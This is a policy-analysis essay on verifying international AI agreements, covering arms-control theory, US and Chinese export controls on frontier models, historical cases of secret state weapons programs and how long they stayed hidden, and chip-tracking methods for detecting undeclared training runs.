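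These examples involve submarines, aircraft and radio, so applying them to AI is an inference. A government would want to hide a software weakness that a model has discovered, as with CANOPY WING, because a rival that learned of it could patch it. It has less reason to hide a model's general ability, since rivals can't patch their systems against a model that writes better code, and a high test score reveals little about how to build the model. A government will therefore probably tolerate public knowledge that its country has strong models, but hide their weights, their training methods and above all what its agencies do with them.

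A restraint agreement would give states, like firms, a reason to hide a forbidden model, because showing it off would mean admitting a breach.

### The price of proving compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why even states that comply seldom invite inspectors in. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack the inspected state or judge its strength. If every level of inspection is either too weak to catch cheating or too revealing to be safe, the two sides can't make a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

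Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a deal without inspections can last if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of the deal, which limits how much the watching state can offer for compliance. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

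If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right side is 3 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the watching state needs at least a 22% chance of detection in each period. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 70, the watching state needs at least a 56% chance. Governments that believe advanced AI would be decisive are in the second case.

The model also assumes that everyone learns at once when the program succeeds. That is reasonable for a product launch but not for an AI model that an intelligence agency uses in secret. When success stays hidden, the cheater loses its reward only if it is detected, and the required chances of detection in the two examples rise to 30% and 60%. This extension is an inference, not a result from the paper, but it gives some support to the claim that state programs need closer watching than firms.

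The paper finds the trade-off in three sets of cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits in that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

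Iraq is the most useful case for a monitor. Although it had nothing to hide, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The rest of the world never became confident that Iraq's weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

AI data centers would probably raise the same fear, though Coe and Vaynman do not discuss them. A building that trains models may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn about all of them. A state might therefore refuse access while complying with the agreement, and treating the refusal as proof of cheating would repeat the mistake over Iraq.

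### Technology with civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have limited some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They compare 24 weapons technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector would see.

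| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone." The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems.

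A technology's category can change as its military and civilian uses become easier or harder to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted inspections that Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart as one spacecraft became able to repair another or sabotage it.

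Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look much like civilian AI and to spread through both armies and economies, and they conclude that efforts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges." As an alternative, they suggest rules about behavior, which a monitor can check by watching what states do. But the monitor sees a violation only after the damage is done. The November understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in military operations is a rule of this kind.

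Their forecast is strongest for agreements that allow civilian AI and forbid military AI. An agreement that limited every training run above a certain size, whoever ran it, would not require anyone to tell the two apart. That would make violations easier to detect, but it would not reduce the fear of what inspectors might learn.

### How the United States withdrew a product

The US order of June 12, which barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how little notice a monitor might get. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter did not specify the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

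The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government does not publish these letters, has used them fairly regularly for chip sales to China, and often follows them with public restrictions.

The public learned of this letter within hours because Anthropic announced it. The shutdown affected every customer because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and no firm can quietly withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. If Commerce had sent it a month earlier, before Fable 5 went on sale, no customer would have lost access, and a monitor might have noticed only that the launch did not happen.

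Secrecy then loosened in stages. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on June 26 let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce ended the order on June 30.

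Courts may prevent a repeat. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the new reading "a considerable stretch," since a user sees a model's answers but never its weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Even if a court rules against the letter, the government could still classify work it pays for.

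### Secret thresholds and secret customers

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a more regular process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified method of measuring models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

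Officials finished the detailed framework in August and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out that US allies would have to guess at its contents. Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, gave some details. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, without clearly defining either condition, and seems to leave out open-weight models. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that limits even the developer's own staff.

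That last provision might slow a firm's internal use of a new model for up to a month, which the parties to an agreement on AI-built AI could well want. But a rival state can't see the slowdown, so it can't give the United States credit for it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the AI evaluation framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages in September, nearly all redacted, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

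An ordinary reason to keep the thresholds secret is that publishing them would tell developers how to score just below them. But the secrecy also means that a foreign monitor can't tell why a launch is late. The model may be under review, the government may have asked the firm not to release it, or the engineers may be behind schedule.

A government could reassure rivals by publishing its rules for using AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a state with powerful AI might signal that it will not abuse the technology, suggests that the United States write down how its agencies may use AI, audit any removal of a model's built-in limits, and change the rules only through a public process. Breaking the rules would then damage the country's reputation. The signal is fairly weak, since a government that meant to cheat could publish the same rules.

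Other models go straight to government customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a family of models built for US national-security agencies and available only to people who work in classified settings. A monitor could learn from the announcement that the models existed, but not how they differed from the commercial ones. Neither the government nor the developer has much reason to say more. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that states want to conceal the tasks, data, models and tests they use in intelligence work, while developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings.

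### Three futures for a Chinese model

In July 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk imagined what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* follows a fictional Z.ai model, GLM 6, through three scenarios:

1. **Ordinary release.** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Beijing tolerates this, but checks the cyber skills of every later model before release.
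2. **Trusted users first.** Ministries and state companies get the model, then provincial governments and firms such as Alibaba and Huawei, and months later everyone else. The public version is deliberately weaker.
3. **Known only by rumor.** The security services keep the real model and Z.ai sells a weakened one. Parts of the deal leak, but outsiders have no proof until less-prepared countries suffer a wave of cyberattacks.

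Four ChinaTalk staff members gave their odds.

| | Ordinary release | Trusted users first | Known only by rumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

These are informed guesses, and it is more useful to see where they disagree than to average them. Jordan thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on to produce breakthroughs. Irene Zhang points to China's long record of secret strategic projects and argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory. Nobody has a confident estimate of China's computing power, and satellite images of a data center don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. Zhang sees staff as the weak point in keeping a project secret, because China has few star AI researchers, they know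 one another, and many have worked abroad. She therefore expects the state to absorb part of an existing firm instead of building a secret laboratory from scratch.

In the third scenario, Z.ai still looks like a normal company because it keeps publishing research and selling consumer models, so a monitor could not rely on the company going silent as a sign of secret work.

China's draft export controls of October 16 do not exactly fit any of the scenarios. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad. Foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely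 exportable.

The American order stopped foreigners from using a model, whereas the Chinese draft would mainly stop them from running one on their own machines. If Beijing applied the draft strictly, American testers would lose the advantage of downloading Chinese models. Through licensing, officials would also learn of a planned export before foreigners did and could stop it quietly.

### Proposals for a state-run project

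Governments could also build frontier AI themselves. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission proposed funding the program through multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies.

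Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred key researchers working at a secure site, mainly to keep China from stealing their methods and weights. Neither proposal depended on hiding that the project existed. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, which it could hardly do in secret.

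Critics including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state facing permanent inferiority would spy on such a project and, if necessary, sabotage it. On this view, the project's secrets would not last long enough to give its owner a safe lead.

Anthropic's June essay on self-improving AI, as quoted by CFR, supports the opposite view: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." Both views can be right, because a new site costing billions is hard to hide, while a run inside a busy commercial data center is not. A government that took over existing facilities would avoid the most visible step, building a new site.

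A government could also classify AI researchers' work without moving them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act, the US law that controls nuclear secrets, as a precedent for classifying AI research done outside government, provided the scheme is constitutional. The paper also describes the limits of nuclear secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard reportedly led colleagues in withholding results before the Second World War, but scientists had already published the basic discoveries behind the bomb. The basic methods of modern AI are public too, so classification could hide only the latest improvements.

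### Signs that work is moving under state secrecy

A monitor may notice changes around a firm before it learns anything about the work, and each of them has an innocent explanation.

If a firm stops releasing models, the cause will usually be ordinary, such as a failed training run, a shortage of chips, or a decision to save improvements for one large launch. Anthropic's delay to its next model for security and safety work would have looked the same from outside. The third ChinaTalk scenario suggests watching for a narrower sign, a firm whose products keep improving at everything except hacking. Even that could mean only that the firm has strengthened its safeguards.

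A firm that used to publish its weights may start selling access instead, or shut foreigners out. Money is the usual reason. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers have already begun closing their models to earn more from them, and closed weights also make copying harder. But a firm that closes its models for profit still wants foreign customers. If it turns away paying foreigners while ministries and state companies keep access, a government order or a legal risk abroad is a more likely reason than profit.

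Travel limits are a weak sign that a government is making AI work secret. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Governments and companies have ordinary reasons for such advice, including fear of arrests, poaching and stolen trade secrets. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI firm, published the weights of V4 Pro more than a year later, so the advice did not mean that the firm was going secret. It would be a stronger sign if a small group of researchers at one firm stopped traveling, publishing and attending conferences at about the same time, though they might have left to found a startup.

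New government contracts are the most common of these changes and the least informative to a monitor, because governments buy AI for tax offices and hospitals as well as for intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all four companies kept selling to the public. A contract for exclusive access to a model, or for far more computing power than the stated task needs, would deserve more attention.

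A firm's public relationship with its government can also mislead. Just Security recounts that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. By June, the company reportedly had engineers working inside the NSA.

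## How past secret state programs were found

Six well-documented cases suggest that secret state programs usually stay hidden for years. Outsiders took between 18 months and 28 years to learn of them, with a median delay of about eight years. Monitors therefore probably can't rely on quick discovery to make up for the weakness of each sign that work has moved under state secrecy.

These figures depend on how a program's start and discovery are defined. Here a program starts when a government begins organized work on it, and is discovered when someone outside that government and its allies first has specific information that it exists. If the only available date is that of a public report, the delay between start and discovery is an upper limit, because a rival's spies may have known earlier.

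### The atomic bomb and the missing physics papers

The Allied bomb project began in Britain in April 1940, when a group of physicists known as the MAUD committee started studying whether a uranium bomb was possible. In July 1941 they reported that it was. The historian David Holloway says the report reached Moscow that October through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). President Roosevelt approved further American work in the same month. Moscow had thus learned of the project about 18 months after it began, before the US Army took it over.

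The Soviet leaders did nothing with the report for almost a year. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin ordered a modest research project on September 28, 1942, after intelligence about German bomb work had arrived by another route. A monitor that doubts accurate information for 11 months loses as much time as if the information had arrived 11 months late.

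Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, inferred the project's existence from American journals, without help from spies. According to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, he noticed that they had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. American researchers were deliberately withholding the papers. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* records that an American scientific committee began persuading them to do so in April 1940 on sensitive subjects, above all uranium fission.

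Flyorov's letter may have had no effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and by then Moscow already had the MAUD report. But Flyorov's inference from the lack of papers was sound, because fission was a new and crowded field that had been producing them regularly, and in the middle of a world war a military explanation was by far the most likely. He could not tell from the silence where the project was, how large it was or how far it had got.

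The same inference would be harder to make about AI. Companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a lack of papers is normal. A monitor would learn more if competing companies and universities all stopped publishing on a whole topic at once, since they have little reason to coordinate.

The Manhattan Project also had many small leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the project's official history, which lists over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been due to carelessness. In 1943 investigators looked into Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

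Germany, the main target of the secrecy, learned little from all this. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in a bugged English country house, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima in August 1945. The delay was thus more than five years for German scientists, against 18 months for the Soviet Union, which, unlike Germany, had well-placed spies in Britain.

Learning that a project exists is easier than judging its progress. The US government had some intelligence about Soviet work on an atomic bomb in 1945. But according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

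### A pharmaceutical company that made weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. Moscow had recently decided to do both on a large scale. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to about November 1969, when President Nixon ended the American program.

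Much of the Soviet bioweapons work had a civilian front. Besides five military sites, *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) lists nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. Wright's (2001) obituary of one of its directors, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, describes Biopreparat as a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organization, with several thousand scientists and technicians.

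Outsiders' best early evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program came from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how a Russian-language magazine reported the leak that November and Western governments alleged a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Some prominent American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the dispute continued until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth 13 years after the accident.

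Proof of the wider program came from defectors. Pasechnik fled to Britain in October 1989, almost 20 years after the decision that Zilinskas describes. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed him to the West in 1992. Even after that, according to *Nuclear blindness*, Western experts had still been unable to visit some of the Russian defense ministry's sites. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies judges that the military part of the program was the larger and more important one, and that outsiders still know nothing about it, at least from published sources.

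### Iraq and Iran

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. It later ran the effort under the name Petrochemical Project 3 and bought equipment through front companies. Some of the work took place at the Tuwaitha research center, in buildings that visiting inspectors did not enter.

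Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb, and in March 1990 British customs officers seized electrical parts suitable for nuclear detonators on their way to Baghdad. But nobody outside Iraq understood the scale of the program. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20.

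Inspectors found Iraq's secret uranium separation program only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi engineer gave himself up to American forces and described the machines Iraq was using to separate uranium. In June 1991, about nine and a half years after the secret effort began, inspectors photographed trucks hauling some of these machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

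Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes the failure to inspections that were designed to focus on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The shock led governments to strengthen the system. AI inspectors who visited only the data centers a state had declared would have the same weakness.

Iran's case shows how much the delay in finding a secret program depends on what outsiders are looking for. Around 2000, Iran started building a large underground enrichment plant near Natanz. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it at a press conference in Washington, and commercial satellite pictures published that December showed the construction. Analysts disagree about whether the group had its own informants or was passing on information from a foreign intelligence service. If the information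 came from a service, some governments knew about the plant in less than two years.

The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had been working on enrichment since 1985. Some of the research took place in a Tehran workshop belonging to a nominal company, Kalaye Electric. Outsiders took about two years to find a huge building site and about 17 years to establish that there was a research program behind it.

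### A discovery that needed no site

Britain kept its secret longer than any of the other governments kept theirs. The secret was a mathematical discovery made at GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency. In January 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Internet security now depends on this idea, called public-key cryptography. Ellis did not know how to make it work. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method in one evening at home, where security rules forbade him to write anything down. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards.

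GCHQ chose to make the work public in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper and a few weeks after his death. There had been rumors, and the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 to ask about them, but no defector or inspector exposed the work.

The discovery resembles the kind of AI advance that would be hardest to detect, such as a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. Three people made it without a laboratory or unusual purchases, so satellites and customs records would not have revealed it.

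GCHQ gained little from the secret, however. The computers of the 1970s were too slow to make the method practical, and the agency hardly used it. Outsiders also found the same ideas on their own. Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead therefore lasted only four to seven years, although it kept the secret for 28. A state with a secret training method would have more to gain because it could use the method at once, but it would have to run the method on many chips.

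### A chip project among companies

The most recent case is a secret Chinese government project in Shenzhen to build a machine that prints the circuits of advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that the project had finished a prototype early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

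The government ran the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinated a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. The security measures resembled those of wartime. Recruits worked under false names, even with former colleagues who recognized them. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed who was buying parts, and few people inside Huawei knew the scope of the work.

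Some evidence was public before the report. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML staff since at least 2020, and a team led by a former head of light-source technology at ASML filed eight patents on such light sources in 18 months. Yet in April 2025 ASML's chief executive thought China would need "many, many years." The prototype became public only after insiders talked to reporters.

The program's start is hard to date. Reuters described a six-year government initiative, and China began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. Counting from 2019, it took about six and a half years for the program to be reported, in December 2025. That report came less than a year after the prototype was completed.

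### The delays compared

| Program | Start | Outsiders learned | Delay | What gave it away | Civilian or commercial cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied atomic bomb | April 1940 | October 1941, in Moscow | 1.5 years | A spy in the British government | None at first; later firms worked as contractors |
| Soviet biological weapons | About November 1969 | October 1989 | 20 years | A defector, after an accident had raised suspicion | Biopreparat and civilian ministries |
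| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Late 1981 | June 1991 | 9.5 years | A defector and postwar inspections | A "petrochemical" project and front companies |
| Natanz plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An exile group, then satellite pictures | A nominal company for earlier research |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | January 1970 | December 1997 | 28 years | GCHQ's own announcement | None needed |
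| Chinese chip-making machine | About 2019 | December 2025 | 6.5 years | Insiders who spoke to reporters | Huawei and other firms |

The delays are 1.5, 2, 6.5, 9.5, 20 and 28 years, with a median of eight. If Iran's delay is counted from its enrichment research in 1985 instead of the building of Natanz, it becomes 17 years and the median rises to about 13. If the Soviet delay ends with the press report on Sverdlovsk, at 10 years, the median stays at eight.

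There is good evidence that state programs can stay hidden, though it is more accurate to say only that they usually stay hidden for years. Commercial sale does not guarantee much faster detection. Volkswagen's cheating and the CFC-11 breach each lasted six or seven years, although the products were on open sale. There are too few state or commercial cases for a difference of a year or two to mean anything.

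Whether the warning came in time to matter may be a better standard than the length of the delay. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls detection early if it happens before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Moscow's discovery of the Allied project, the Reuters report and the exposure of Natanz all meet that standard. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, but it took a war to expose its program. The world learned about Biopreparat long after the Soviet Union had built its weapons.

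People inside or close to the programs supplied the decisive information in most cases. Satellite pictures and environmental samples were better at confirming what an informant had already said. This suggests that AI monitors should value sources inside the laboratories at least as highly as images of data centers, though a three-person project has very few potential informants.

At least four of the six governments used companies or civilian bodies in ways that helped hide the work. Someone checking only military laboratories would have missed most of Biopreparat.

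### The weapons that Iraq did not have

Pressure to detect programs early can also lead a monitor to believe in programs that don't exist. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, a large American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

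Much of the evidence had an innocent explanation that analysts rejected. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA took to be parts for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes better suited to artillery rockets. Claims about mobile germ-weapon laboratories came largely from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made them up. Human sources had revealed the truth about the Soviet program in 1989 and the Iraqi program in 1991, but Curveball helped to mislead Washington in 2003.

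Inspectors had meanwhile returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. Shortly before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The US government took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding the program well. Analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991. The commission that investigated the intelligence failure for President Bush called them "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons, and found that Iraq's earlier deception had shaped their assumptions.

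Governments can cause false alarms on purpose, too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert American campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine biological weapons program. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that Washington was cheating and so encouraged Moscow's own program. A state that bluffed about secret AI work could likewise encourage a wavering rival to break an agreement.

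### How often intelligence agencies were right

Famous failures are a poor guide to an agency's usual performance, so some political scientists have checked the accuracy of large sets of old estimates. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Almost 80% of those he could test were correct.

Analysts' accuracy improved sharply over the years this average covers. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that they were right 39% of the time in 1957 and 92% in 1960. Their predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons came true 44% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 84% of the time from 1960 to 1966. The predictions they made with certainty also became more reliable, with 6 of 14 correct in the earlier period and 29 of 31 in the later one.

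Miller attributes the change to learning from early mistakes. Spy satellites, which the United States began using just before the improvement, are a less likely explanation because they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. Photographs also revealed little about intentions. American analysts could not determine from images of India's nuclear facilities whether India would decide to build a bomb.

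Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and reported even better results in Good Authority. American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the 2003 overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs was a rare exception.

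Alexander Montgomery-Amo, a political scientist at Reed College, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, he studied American analyses of 16 countries thought to have pursued the bomb and found that the United States had overestimated the capabilities of nine. He saw 2003 as part of a pattern in which existing policy distorts intelligence. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Bollfrass counted individual estimates and Montgomery-Amo counted countries. A few countries with many sound or low estimates could outweigh several with exaggerated ones.

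Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs, especially those that also produced nuclear energy. An AI industry that serves a whole economy would be larger and more varied than any nuclear program, so the amount of visible activity may not help a monitor much. However, Bollfrass found that stricter inspections of civilian sites tended to go with better intelligence about the whole country, because inspectors make it harder to hide secret work nearby.

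These scores all concern nuclear weapons, and most of them measure the work of the world's best-funded intelligence services. The analysts also knew roughly what a nuclear program had to contain. A smaller state watching for a new kind of AI training would have neither advantage.

### Programs that nobody found

The six cases are a biased sample because historians can describe only the secret programs that have been discovered. Baker counts no known major failures for the strongest nuclear verification systems, but that count would miss any undiscovered failures. If three more programs, each over 20 years old, remain undiscovered, adding them to the six would raise the median delay from eight years to 20. No one knows how many undiscovered programs exist, if any.

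Some of the dates instead make detection look slower than it was, because a foreign service that knew about Natanz or the Shenzhen machine early on may never say so. Correcting for this can shorten a known delay by a few years at most, but the delay for an undiscovered program can keep growing indefinitely.

Four of the programs also had to build or handle things that outsiders could physically find. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet bomb within days of the test, and in 2003 inspectors found traces of enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric even though Iran had renovated the building. Anthrax from Sverdlovsk killed people, and their bodies were physical evidence. Cocks's method left nothing to sample, and a better way of training a model also leaves nothing to sample until somebody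 uses it at scale.

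## Searching for a project that sells nothing

A better training method starts to leave traces when someone runs it on thousands of chips. With no product to test, a monitor has to look for those chips, the electricity and buildings they need, and the few people who know how to train large models on them.

In a 2024 paper on verification, Wasil and colleagues described ten methods for detecting undeclared data centers and training runs above an agreed limit. They grouped the methods by how much the monitor depends on the state it suspects.

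| Group | Methods | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Little or nothing from the suspected state |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Permission to enter |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, automatic reports from chips about their use | Rules that put special features in chips |

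National technical means are a state's own ways of watching other states without their consent, such as satellites and intercepted signals. They can reveal sites that appear on no official list, and so can whistleblowers, who fit the term loosely. Inspectors see only the sites a state opens to them, and tracking devices miss any chip that doesn't carry one.

### Chips before buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on AI chips and their supply chain rather than on searching for secret data centers, for four reasons. Developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several sites, so a large project may not need a large building. Hidden data centers may also be hard to detect. Chips are more closely tied to the activity that an agreement limits, since a data center can be used for almost any kind of computing.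 And very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a monitor has only a few places to watch. The paper still recommends watching data centers, but predicts that tracking chips will be more reliable.

The monitor would first establish where the chips are, from declarations and inspections or by watching the factories. It would then keep track of them with security cameras or a feature in the chip that confirms its location. A chip with this feature would exchange messages with servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's message must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors could start counting chips right away, but location checks need more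 secure hardware.

Baker and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. A monitor has to check that declared uses of AI chips comply and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. Their "six layers" of verification are largely independent ways of doing this. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to these six.

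In their view, each layer could be enough to verify compliance by itself once fully built. The hardware layers are a long way from that, because someone has to design, test and install the equipment. Whistleblower and interview programs need much less preparation. So if two governments signed an agreement next year, their monitors would depend mostly on people to find hidden projects, and on records to know how many chips to look for.

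### Production and sales records

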